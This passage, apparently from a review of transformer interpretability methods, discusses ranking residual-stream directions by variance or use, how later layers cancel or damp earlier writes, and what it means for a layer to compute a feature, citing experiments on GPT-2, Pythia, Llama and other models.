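In all ten models, scrambling 12 random directions had a weaker effect than scrambling either of the top two groups. High-variance directions mattered more here, which is the best evidence for ranking by variance. Part of the reason is that rotating large values moves the stream farther than rotating small ones, so the test measures variance and reading weight together, as in the formula for Var(r · h). The difference between the second and third groups was small enough to be due to chance.

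The model also uses the thousands of directions outside the top two groups. When Guda scrambled all of them once, early in the network, the next-token probabilities changed 50 to 1,000 times as much as they did after the same kind of one-time intervention on either top group. Each direction contributes little, but their combined effect is large because there are so many. These directions also contain most of the average state across the prompts, which later layers use even though it contributes nothing to the variance.

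### The sample decides what counts as high variance

Suppose a direction has the value 10 when a model reads code and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 in a sample with 1% code and 25 in a sample with 50% code. In a sample of novels, its variance is 0, so PCA would rank it last. The model uses the direction on code in the same way in all three cases.

A small sample makes this worse, because one state from each of 96 prompts can vary along at most 95 directions. PCA therefore assigns zero variance to the other 4,001 directions in a stream 4,096 wide. In Guda's models, the variance in the top group was spread over about 4 directions for short-answer questions and about 14 for story openings. The width of the stream made no detectable difference to these figures.

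Guda also found much more important directions by running PCA on a different sample of states. The three groups in the table came from comparing different prompts. Guda then ran PCA on how the rest of the stream changed from one generated token to the next, and scrambled the top directions, usually 64 of them. This ruined 92.3% of outputs, compared with 4–9% for the earlier groups. The number of directions can't explain much of this difference, since the third group had up to 51.

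Average loss can hide the same problem, because removing low-variance directions that matter only on rare or difficult text barely changes the average. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Friedman and colleagues simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of the vectors that determine its attention. The simplified model was accurate on data like its training data but did not generalise properly to harder tests. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder tests needed complex features, which tend to have low variance. The 39% figure for attention writes applies to SlimPajama as a whole, and might be higher for an unusual kind of text within it.

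### Ranking directions by use

The most direct alternative is to rank directions by how much the loss rises when each one is deleted. Deleting a unit direction v from a state h means replacing h with h − (h · v)v. The rise in loss reflects both the size of the signal along v and how strongly later layers read it.

The result depends on how researchers delete the direction. Later layers may compensate for the deletion, as they do when researchers ablate a head. When Guda scrambled the top-variance group once, near the start of the network, the stream's direction within that group turned by about 100°. By the second-to-last layer, it was back to within 2° of normal in all seven models without mixtures of experts. A single early deletion could therefore make an important direction look unimportant. Deletion also removes the average value along v, which PCA ignores, so deleting a direction with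 almost no variance can still seriously harm the model's performance. There are also infinitely many directions, so researchers need some other way to choose which ones to test.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, chooses candidates from the model's weights, using a method called reader-writer PCA. For a unit direction v and a weight matrix X that reads from or writes to the stream, the coupling is

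```
C²(X, v) = ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²
```

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This is the fraction of the matrix's squared weight that lies along v. For the neuron with weights (1, 3), the coupling is 1/10 with language and 9/10 with sarcasm, the reverse of their variance shares. Reader-writer PCA adds up the couplings over the four matrices of every attention head, the embeddings and the unembedding, then finds the perpendicular directions with the highest totals. Every matrix gets an equal vote.

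Wang used the method to look for directions behind induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Because induction depends on position, Wang took the ten directions with the highest totals and picked the two whose coupling to position was strongest relative to their coupling to token identity. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict random tokens, so any improvement on the second block must come from copying. Wang deleted the two directions at the input of every layer and before the unembedding, and compared this with deleting the top two principal components of the stream in the middle of the network.

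Each table cell shows the share of the copying ability that Wang's deletion destroyed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss).

| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
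| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the copying ability and raised the loss by at most 0.2 nats. In the GPT-2 models, deleting the pair of directions found from the weights hurt copying about as much as deleting the top principal components, but did much less general damage. The Pythia result is weak evidence about copying in particular. A rise of 8 nats in the loss cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 3,000, and a model that can hardly predict text will fail at copying too.

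The ordinary PCA column shows that the model depends heavily on the stream's top two components. But in five of the six models, the plane they span shares a direction almost exactly with the plane of the two coordinates that have the largest activations, so massive activations probably cause much of the rise in loss. Models can depend on such values as near-constants, so the rise doesn't show that the components carry information about the particular text. A fairer test would also replace the values with their averages for that kind of token, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did for massive activations.

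Reader-writer PCA leaves out the MLP neurons, and it measures which connections the weights allow, not how often the model uses them. A matrix might be tuned to a direction that rarely carries a signal. Wang also used prior knowledge about induction to choose the two positional directions. In Pythia-160M, removing the two directions with the highest totals destroyed only 46% of the copying ability, compared with 95.8% for the two Wang chose. Because Pythia has no matrix of position vectors, Wang had to estimate one from the model's activations, so the method doesn't rely on the weights alone for those models.

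### Legitimate uses of a variance share

Variance shares are well suited to compression. The top k principal components rebuild the centred vectors with as little squared error as any k directions can, and that error equals the variance in the components left out. For the attention writes in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, about 1,600 numbers can replace the original 4,096 with little effect on average loss. Squared error treats every direction as equally important, so one should measure the loss on the text that matters before relying on such a compression.

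An unusually large share can also mean that a few outlying tokens dominate the variance, as they do in models with massive activations.

PCA can also supply a basis for other methods. Many sparse autoencoders trained on attention writes contain "dead" features, which never activate, and Wang and colleagues found more of these where the effective rank was lower. Random starting directions often point into parts of the stream where attention writes almost nothing, so Wang and colleagues started the features within the space of the top principal components. Together with an optimiser designed for sparse updates, this cut the proportion of dead features from 87% to under 1% in an autoencoder with a million features.

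Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, similarly applied PCA to attention heads in vision models. They chose short text descriptions to match what each head represents, then repeated this using only the head's first principal component. The two sets of descriptions were nearly identical for some heads but differed substantially for others, whose roles seemed to be spread over several components. To adapt a model to a task, Basile and colleagues therefore kept the principal components as axes but learned each one's weight from the task. This came close to the performance of full fine-tuning with as little as one ten-thousandth as many trained parameters.

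## Writes that later layers cancel

A layer's write has a weight of 1 in the running sum even if a later layer adds its exact negative. A layer can therefore have a large contribution score for something that has almost vanished from the final state. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space in the stream by cancelling earlier writes. Later experiments measured this cancellation, first for a single attention head and then for whole neighbouring layers.

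### What remains of a write

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe erasure in three steps. A component writes a vector to the stream. Other components read it and use it. Then a later component reads it and writes its negative, in whole or in part. To measure how much of a write b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

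```
PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²
```

The ratio is 1 if a equals b, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and −1 if a equals −b. Unlike cosine similarity, it depends on the length of a. Because the dot product is additive, the stream's ratio is the sum of the ratios of all the writes in it.

The earlier toy model had the embedding (0, 2) and the writes (3, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 1). With the first write as b, the ratios are:

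| Term | Its own ratio | Stream's ratio after it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Write 1: (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Write 2: (−2, 1) | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Write 3: (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The ratio is back up to 0.67 at the end, but this doesn't mean that two-thirds of the first write survived. The third layer may have written along that direction independently of the first write, and the ratio combines its contribution with what was already there.

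A negative ratio isn't enough to establish erasure either. Two random directions in a stream 512 numbers wide typically have a cosine of about 0.044 in size (1/√512), and it is negative half the time. The projection ratio multiplies this cosine by ‖a‖/‖b‖. If a is the whole stream and is 20 times as long as the write b, chance alone typically moves the ratio up or down by about 0.9. A ratio produced by chance should change sign from one text to the next, and it shouldn't depend on whether the second component can read what the first one wrote. Even consistent opposition may be a fixed write rather than a response to the first component, and only an intervention can show which. Erasure happens in an ordinary run, whereas self-repair is what later layers do after someone has damaged the model.

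### One head in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They ran it on 300 random samples of its training data and followed the output of every component through the stream. The clearest case of cancellation was head 2 in layer 0, or L0H2 (both numbers count from 0).

The stream's ratio stays at about 1 from when L0H2 writes its output until the end of layer 1. The attention sublayer of layer 2 then lowers it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer consistently write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they remove a median of about 91% of its output. The middle half of cases runs from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes remove more than L0H2 wrote.

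To test whether these heads were reacting to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the vectors that the heads copy and transform, leaving everything else unchanged, including where the heads attended. The stream's ratio after the sublayer was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. This rules out both chance and a fixed write that happens to point the other way. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this route. The ratio in the altered run still fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components can also erase L0H2's output.

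Direct logit attribution gives both the writer and its erasers large scores with opposite signs. Janiak and colleagues scored these components at every position in 30 training samples by their contribution to the difference between the logits of the model's top two tokens. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the write that disappeared when the heads couldn't read L0H2. The writer's and erasers' scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so for every 1 that L0H2 seemed to add to the difference, the erasers subtracted 0.61 on average. This is less than 91%, so the cancellation was apparently less complete along the directions that separate the top two tokens than along the write as a whole.

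### The same score for any text

Such a score is easy to misread. Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors lie along L0H2's usual output, and found " bottom", " State", " Church" and the double underscore that begins some Python method names. For each token, they then wrote a prompt that it would naturally follow. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts " bottom", with a logit 1.07 higher than that of " top". Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a substantial share of the credit, but this doesn't show that the head noticed the word "top" and worked out the alternative, because " bottom" was selected to match the head's usual output.

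But when the researchers fed L0H2 the input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length, its score for " bottom" over " top" hardly changed. The head pushes towards " bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. The same swap drastically changed the scores of the other heads with high attribution on these prompts, as expected of heads that use the context.

In this example, L0H2's write is nearly constant, at least for a given position in the text, and later heads erase it. Subtracting the write's average at that position would have removed most of the misleading score, but that wouldn't help with an erased write that varied from text to text. The unchanged score isn't evidence of erasure by itself, because a head with a constant, uncancelled bias towards " bottom" would behave the same way. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the blocked route.

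Janiak and colleagues advise testing many prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push averages out by helping on some and hurting on others. They also advise combining direct logit attribution with patching. They acknowledge that they studied one head in one model, and they deliberately chose prompts on which its score would mislead. Their result proves that attribution scores can fail this way, but it doesn't show how often they do in larger models.

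### Neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues looked for cancellation on a larger scale by computing the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers at about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Neighbouring layers opposed each other in five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In those five families, the average cosine between neighbours was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers farther apart mostly wrote at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

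If two neighbouring writes are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the second removes 20% of the first. Only 4% of the second write's squared length lies in the direction opposite the first.

This cosine compares two consecutive writes, and it can be very different from the cosine between a write and the whole stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and includes the previous write, which has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest of the stream. If the next write also has length 1, has a cosine of −0.2 with the previous write, and is otherwise at right angles to the stream, its cosine with the whole stream is only −0.02. Middle layers can therefore look as if they are adding something new while each partly undoes the layer before it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that middle layers' writes are nearly perpendicular to the stream, which gives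 this appearance.

The figure of −0.2 may be too strong as an average. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran the released code on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the original work. They agree that the opposition is real, but they got an average of −0.12 over the early and middle layers, where the effect is supposed to occur. The strongest single pair in those layers reached −0.21. The average over all neighbouring pairs was about −0.03.

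Patrawala and colleagues compared the opposition with two null models of how large the cosines would be if neighbouring layers wrote independently. The first treats both writes as random vectors in a stream 4,096 numbers wide. The cosine then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below the mean. But real writes are far from random, with 80% of their variance in the top 500–800 principal components in the layers concerned. The second null model therefore pairs one layer's real write at one token with the next layer's real write at a different token. These cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean.

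Real neighbouring layers can't be independent, because each one reads a stream that contains the previous layer's write. The null models show that the opposition is far too large to come from geometry and chance alone, but they don't show that the second layer is responding to the first. The scaling experiment described earlier is evidence that it is, because the opposition grew almost in proportion to the first write, though the response began to level off at much larger scales.

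The opposition also develops only with training. In checkpoints of OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent opposition after 5% of training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models followed a similar course.

The MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling. They write against both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention sublayer, whereas attention sublayers tend to write in similar directions. Cancellation also varies by token. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged about 12.4 neighbouring pairs of writes with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts too. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend more on their context, and they found about one additional opposing pair for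 every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

### Does the next layer choose what to cancel?

A layer could produce the same negative cosine by shrinking the whole previous write a little or by deleting some parts of it and leaving the rest. Patrawala and colleagues tried to tell these two computations apart with the second layer's Jacobian, a matrix J. Adding a small change Δ to the layer's input changes its write by about JΔ, so the layer opposes the change if Δ · JΔ is negative.

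They worked with the symmetrised Jacobian J̄ = (J + Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Δ · J̄Δ equals Δ · JΔ for every Δ, and the eigenvectors of J̄ are at right angles to one another. The layer fully cancels a small addition to the stream along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, and adds half as much again along one with eigenvalue 0.5.

They took 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other. For each case, they picked the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier layer's write was largest. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, whereas in 50 cases without opposition they had a single peak at 0. They concluded that the second layer completely reverses some parts of the write and strengthens others.

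From this, Patrawala and colleagues developed the "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, with more context, would cancel the first two. They state that they didn't test the hypothesis, and they never identified a feature that one layer wrote and the next removed.

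Even the more limited claim, that the cancellation is selective, has weak support. The fifty eigenvectors hold only about 15% or slightly more of the write's variance (its squared length), so the two clusters may leave out as much as 85% of it. Part of that 15% also comes from picking the largest values. If one measures a random vector along 4,096 perpendicular axes and keeps the fifty on which it extends farthest, those fifty hold about 10% of its squared length.

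The symmetrised Jacobian also misses any response at right angles to the change that caused it. This can make ordinary computation look like rejection. Imagine a layer that shrinks both numbers of a two-number stream by a quarter, and also reads the first number and adds 1.5 times its value to the second:

```
J = | −0.25    0   |        J̄ = | −0.25   0.75 |
    |  1.5   −0.25 |             |  0.75  −0.25 |
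```

The eigenvalues of J̄ are −1, along (1, −1), and 0.5, along (1, 1). Patrawala and colleagues found the same values, but this layer shrinks everything equally and computes a second feature from the first, without selecting anything for removal. An earlier write of (1, 0) has half its squared length along each eigenvector, so it would appear half rejected and half promoted. Real layers may not work like this, but finding two clusters of eigenvalues doesn't rule it out.

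Another difficulty is that a Jacobian describes small changes, and a whole write isn't small. Patrawala and colleagues found that the approximation had an error of about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of the write, but cancelling the write is a change ten times that size. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results suggest that this is less of a problem than it might seem, at least along the write's own direction. When they set the write to half or one and a half times its size, the next MLP's response deviated from a straight line by only 6–22% of its response to the whole write, depending on the model. A separate test found one clear exception in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where small changes along the previous write produced an opposing response but removing the whole write produced almost none.

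### A comparison with another token's write

A selective layer should treat the write it has just received differently from other vectors. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the Jacobian analysis on the same model and text with two more directions: the previous layer's write at a different token, and a random vector.

For the token's own previous write, 37% of the fifty eigenvalues were below −0.75 and 29% were above 0.25. For the other token's write, the figures were 41% and 16%. Both had the two clusters, although the second layer had never received the other token's write at that position. The response along the full direction was also similar. To a first approximation, the layer shrinks the token's own previous write by 34%, the other token's write by 35%, and a random direction by 31%. If the top fifty eigenvectors hold 15% of the token's own previous write, then even eigenvalues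 of −1 for all fifty would account for only 15 of those 34 percentage points.

This is consistent with the second null model, in which writes from different tokens hardly opposed each other. A layer that shrinks whatever it reads will oppose only writes that are in the stream it reads, and in that null model the other token's write was never in the stream at that position.

The comparison undermines the main argument for selective cancellation but doesn't rule out selection altogether. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared whole writes and random directions, and they note that testing whether the model singles out particular features would require a dictionary of features. The share of strongly positive eigenvalues was also higher for the token's own write (29% against 16%), so the strengthening may be more specific than the cancelling.

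### How closed gates shrink the stream

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace most of the shrinkage to the activation function in gated MLPs. A gated neuron multiplies two linear projections of its input after passing one of them, the gate, through a function such as SiLU. The gate is considered closed when its input is negative, but SiLU then outputs a small negative number, as low as −0.278, instead of zero.

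A neuron whose output vector points along the direction it reads can strengthen or weaken what it read, depending on its gate. If its ungated reading is 2, a gate input of 3 gives an activation of 2.86 × 2 = 5.7, which strengthens what it read. A gate input of −1 gives an activation of −0.27 × 2 = −0.54, so the neuron writes weakly against what it read. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 62% and 83% of the gates in the early and middle layers were closed at a typical token. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in those layers had an output vector pointing at least partly along what they read. A single closed gate has very little effect, but together they shrink the average direction considerably. Averaged over directions, the MLPs remove 15–46% of what they read.

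Neighbouring layers don't always oppose each other as a result, because the next layer also writes along the previous write for other reasons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan separate the parts by removing the previous write from the MLP's input:

```
projection ratio of next write = A + C − D
```

A is what the attention sublayer writes along the previous write. C is what the MLP would write along it anyway, even without the previous write in its input. D, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along it because the previous write is there. The layers cancel when D is larger than A + C. These are averages over the early and middle layers, after removing each layer's average write and the five coordinates with the largest values:

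| Model | A | C | D | A + C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

GPT-2, one of the original exceptions, also damps the previous write, but it adds more in that direction than it removes. It has no gates, and its damping comes mainly from active neurons that write in the opposite direction to what they read, so closed gates aren't the only possible cause. Whether Phi-3-mini, the other exception, still counts as one depends on the measurement. The average cosine between its neighbouring writes is 0.08, but it falls to −0.05 when each layer's average write is subtracted.

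Patrawala and colleagues found it puzzling that a model would erase information after only one layer could have used it. Damping is a less puzzling explanation. In the gated models, an MLP two layers after a write still damps it 90–95% as strongly as the MLP in the next layer does. But by then, the layer in between has often removed part of the write, and attention has added more along its direction, so the average cosine is close to zero. The opposition can therefore be concentrated in neighbouring layers even if those layers are not specialised to cancel each other's writes.

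The best evidence for this mechanism comes from removing it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually reducing the negative side of its gates to zero. The average cosine between neighbours went from −0.18 to 0.02, but stayed at −0.17 in a copy trained the same way with unchanged gates. The cancellation also stopped in Llama-3.2-1B, though this was tested in only one run. Both models became worse at predicting text than their copies with unchanged gates, by 0.17 and 0.34 nats respectively. This decline can't be attributed to the missing cancellation alone, because changing the gates affected everything else the neurons did. The main measurements cover models of at most 8 billion parameters and short extracts from 16 documents, although repeating them on another set of texts gave nearly the same numbers.

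### Reading a split when writes cancel

A feature that a researcher finds in one layer's write may be much weaker or gone a layer later. Averages don't reliably predict what happens to a particular feature, because individual directions vary so much. In the gated models, the next MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions and shrinks some of the others far more than average. L0H2's output passed through a whole layer almost unchanged before six heads removed most of it. To find out whether a given feature lasts, a researcher has to follow its value through the later states.

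Patrawala and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output can't separate features that will last from those the next layer will reverse. They suggest this may be why many feature descriptions fit the text poorly, and why steering a model can take a push of up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. Both suggestions are untested, and steering would also need large pushes if the next layer simply shrank every direction. They also expect transcoders to handle cancellation better.

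Adding up the contributions of several layers can hide cancellation between them. Suppose layer 12 writes 6 along a sentiment direction and layer 13 writes −5. A chart that groups the two layers shows a total of 1, the same as for a pair that writes 0.5 each. Summing positive and negative contributions separately would distinguish the two pairs, giving 6 and −5 for the first and 1 and 0 for the second.

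The separate scores can also mislead, by making layer 13's −5 look like a response to negative sentiment in the text. If the layer's MLP damps the previous write by 0.28, the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then about 1.7 of the 5 is what it would subtract from a typical write of that size, whatever the write represented. Only the other 3.3 might need an explanation involving sentiment.

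## What it means for a layer to compute a feature

When people say that a layer "computes" a feature, they may mean that it is the first layer after which a probe can decode the feature, that it writes most of the feature, that it forms the feature from other information, that it reads the feature for some further purpose, or that the output depends on the feature through that layer. A layer can write much of a feature, and that contribution can last to the end of the network, even if the model formed the feature in a different layer.

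### An example in which all five differ

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a model predicts "basketball" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. An attention head copies "Michael" to the "Jordan" position. MLPs at that position combine the two names and recall the sport, and another head carries the result to the last token.

The table fills in this outline with made-up details for a 12-layer model and the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The feature is "basketball" at the "Jordan" position.

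| Question | Layer | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a probe first decode the feature? | 1 | A head copies "Michael" to "Jordan", and a probe trained on athletes' names can now pick out the basketball players |
| Where does the model form it? | 3 | The MLP responds to the two names together and writes 2 along the basketball direction |
| Where does the model write most of it? | 5 | The MLP reads that 2 and writes 6 more |
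| Where does the model first use it for something else? | 7 | A head at "plays" reads it and writes "this is about a team game", which doesn't affect the answer |
| Where does the answer depend on it? | 9 | A head at "of" carries it to the last token, where it raises the logit for " basketball" |

After layer 1, nothing in the stream represents basketball yet. The probe succeeds because it learned in training which names belong to basketball players. Contribution scores at "Jordan" point to layer 5, and scores at the last token point to layer 9, so neither identifies layer 3. Deleting the feature at "Jordan" changes the answer only if the deletion happens before the head in layer 9 reads the feature.

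Forming the feature from other information is probably closest to what most people mean by computing it. To get from "layer 5 has the largest contribution score for basketball" to "layer 5 computes basketball", one has to assume that:

1. the feature is one direction;
2. the direction is the same at every layer;
3. the layer's input did not already imply the write;
4. the write is not a copy from another token;
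5. one layer does the work.

In the example, the conclusion is wrong about layer 5 because that layer's input already contained the feature. It would also be wrong about layer 9, because what that layer writes is a copy. Each assumption therefore needs its own evidence.

### One feature, one direction

A contribution score needs a single direction, but some features may need several. Suppose a model stored the time as a point on a clock face, with 12 o'clock at (0, 1), 3 o'clock at (1, 0), 6 o'clock at (0, −1) and 9 o'clock at (−1, 0). A layer that adds three hours would write (1, −1) at 12 o'clock and (−1, 1) at 6 o'clock. Along the 3 o'clock direction, these writes score 1 and −1, even though the layer added three hours both times. Scoring along both the 3 o'clock and 12 o'clock directions would solve the problem, but a researcher would need to know about the circle first.

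Even when one direction is enough, an accurate probe may not have found it. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they had language models write matched stories expressing one side or the other, and took the difference between the two sides' average states as the feature direction. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random story from one side scores higher than a random story from the other, so guessing would give 0.5.

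With only 8 stories per side, the directions separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. At a cosine of 0.45, a write of length 1 can have a projection of 0.89 on one direction and 0 on the other, so two researchers with equally good probes could credit different layers with computing the feature.

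More data solves this problem. Directions from two separate halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine above 0.99. Adding the directions to the stream also made the models' text express the concepts, so a single direction seems a reasonable summary of each of these concepts. Still, the same concept contrasted with a different opposite can give a different direction, so Scherbakov and colleagues treat the concept and its opposite together as the unit.

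### A direction that lasts from layer to layer

Suppose layer 4 writes a feature as (0, 1). Layer 10 reads it and writes (1, −1), so the final state holds the feature as (1, 0). Along this final direction, layer 4 contributes 0 and layer 10 contributes 1. The split therefore attributes the whole feature to layer 10, which only moved it to a new direction.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream states from every layer of a model to test how many layers a direction lasts. The layers share the autoencoder, so each feature has the same direction at every layer. Because the stream carries information forward, they expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

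At any one token, a feature was often active at only a single layer, but that layer differed from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a given feature was active was 54–88% of the variance for all features together. At a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of that feature's variance over all the tokens.

One possible cause is that the model gradually rotates its feature directions from layer to layer. To check, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, which applies a learned transformation to bring each layer's states closer to the coordinates of the last layer. Features then stayed on for somewhat more layers at a single token, but the overall pattern was the same. The autoencoder may also be part of the cause, because in the main experiments it kept only the 32 strongest features for each state. A feature could therefore switch off if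 later writes outranked it, even while its own write was still in the stream.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, describe features as more stable, citing earlier work in which most features in the stream changed little between layers. They trace a feature by finding its closest match one layer back, then that feature's closest match, and so on, because matching features directly between distant layers is difficult.

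A feature can look almost the same in adjacent layers and still be hard to recognise ten layers later, because small changes add up. If a direction has a cosine of 0.9 with its match in the next layer, and each step turns it towards a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the cosine after ten layers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a particular reader of the stream, such as the unembedding vector for " basketball" or a given neuron's input weights. These vectors are fixed, so scoring the earlier writes along one of them shows exactly what each write supplied to that reader. The result applies only to that reader's input, not to "the feature" in general.

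### What the layer's input already contained

A useful test of whether an MLP computes a feature is whether a weighted sum of its input could already have given the feature. Testing whether the input determines the feature is less useful. An MLP's write at a token depends only on the stream at that token, so its input always determines its output, and if that ruled out computation, no MLP would ever compute anything.

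A review's words can be positive (p = 1) or negative (p = −1), and its tone can be sincere (s = 1) or sarcastic (s = −1). The reviewer's real opinion is p × s. If the stream holds p and s along separate directions and all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of p and s correlates with the real opinion. An MLP that writes p × s to the stream therefore makes a new feature available to later layers. By contrast, layer 5 in the basketball example reads 2 and writes 6 more, so it only amplifies a feature that was already there.

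Laptev and colleagues tried to separate these cases with sparse autoencoders trained on the stream, the MLP writes and the attention writes. For each feature at a layer's output, they looked for features with nearly the same direction in the layer's input and in its two writes:

| Close match in the layer's input? | Close match in a write? | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The stream carried the feature through |
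| Yes | Yes | A sublayer processed an existing feature |
| No | Yes | A sublayer may have created the feature |
| No | No | The method can't explain it |

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the share of features that appeared to come from an MLP alone fell after layer 18, while the share carried through by the residual stream rose. This suggests that late layers create fewer new features. But a layer that only rotates an existing feature to a new direction would also appear to have created one, so comparing directions can't show whether a feature is new.

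The words in a text can reveal a concept without any computation by the model. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier for their English stories that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and its median AUROC was 0.986. An apology, for instance, is a strong sign that a story is about admitting an error. A probe on Qwen3-8B given 128 tokens also reached an AUROC of 0.95 at every layer. For concepts like these, the first layer where a probe can decode the concept mostly shows how much the vocabulary reveals.

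For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the directions. In the middle of Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, so the model doesn't seem to rely only on a few telltale words.

A layer that amplifies a feature can also be essential to the answer without computing anything new. A neuron might respond only when the basketball feature exceeds 5, so a value of 2 would have no effect on the neuron until layer 5 amplified the feature. And since the MLPs in many gated models remove part of whatever they read, an early feature may need reinforcement to last.

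### Copies from other tokens

Factual recall is the best-known case of one token receiving information that the model assembled at another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", in the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J.

Preventing the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The window was nine layers wide in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35–45%, and that effect peaked at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject later.

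Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, according to Wikipedia. The proportion rose through the network to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's embeddings. They then switched off the MLP or attention writes at that position for ten layers at a time and concluded that the early MLPs were the main source of the related tokens.

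A per-layer split at the last token would give much of the credit for "Apple" to an upper attention layer. The early MLPs did much of the computation, but they wrote at a different token, so they don't appear in that split.

Attention can select and supply attributes as well as copy them. By the upper layers, the state at "Beats Music" contains many related attributes, and an attention head has to pick out the owner. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads did this in about 70% of predictions, and that the heads' own weights often mapped subjects to their attributes. If "Apple" is already strong at the source token, the head has mostly copied it, but if the source holds only the identity of Beats Music, the head's weights have supplied the fact. To tell these cases apart, one has to score both the source token's state and the head's write.

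Later work has kept the outline but complicated the details. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers now think several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall at the subject's last token, so one can't assume that MLPs compute and attention copies.

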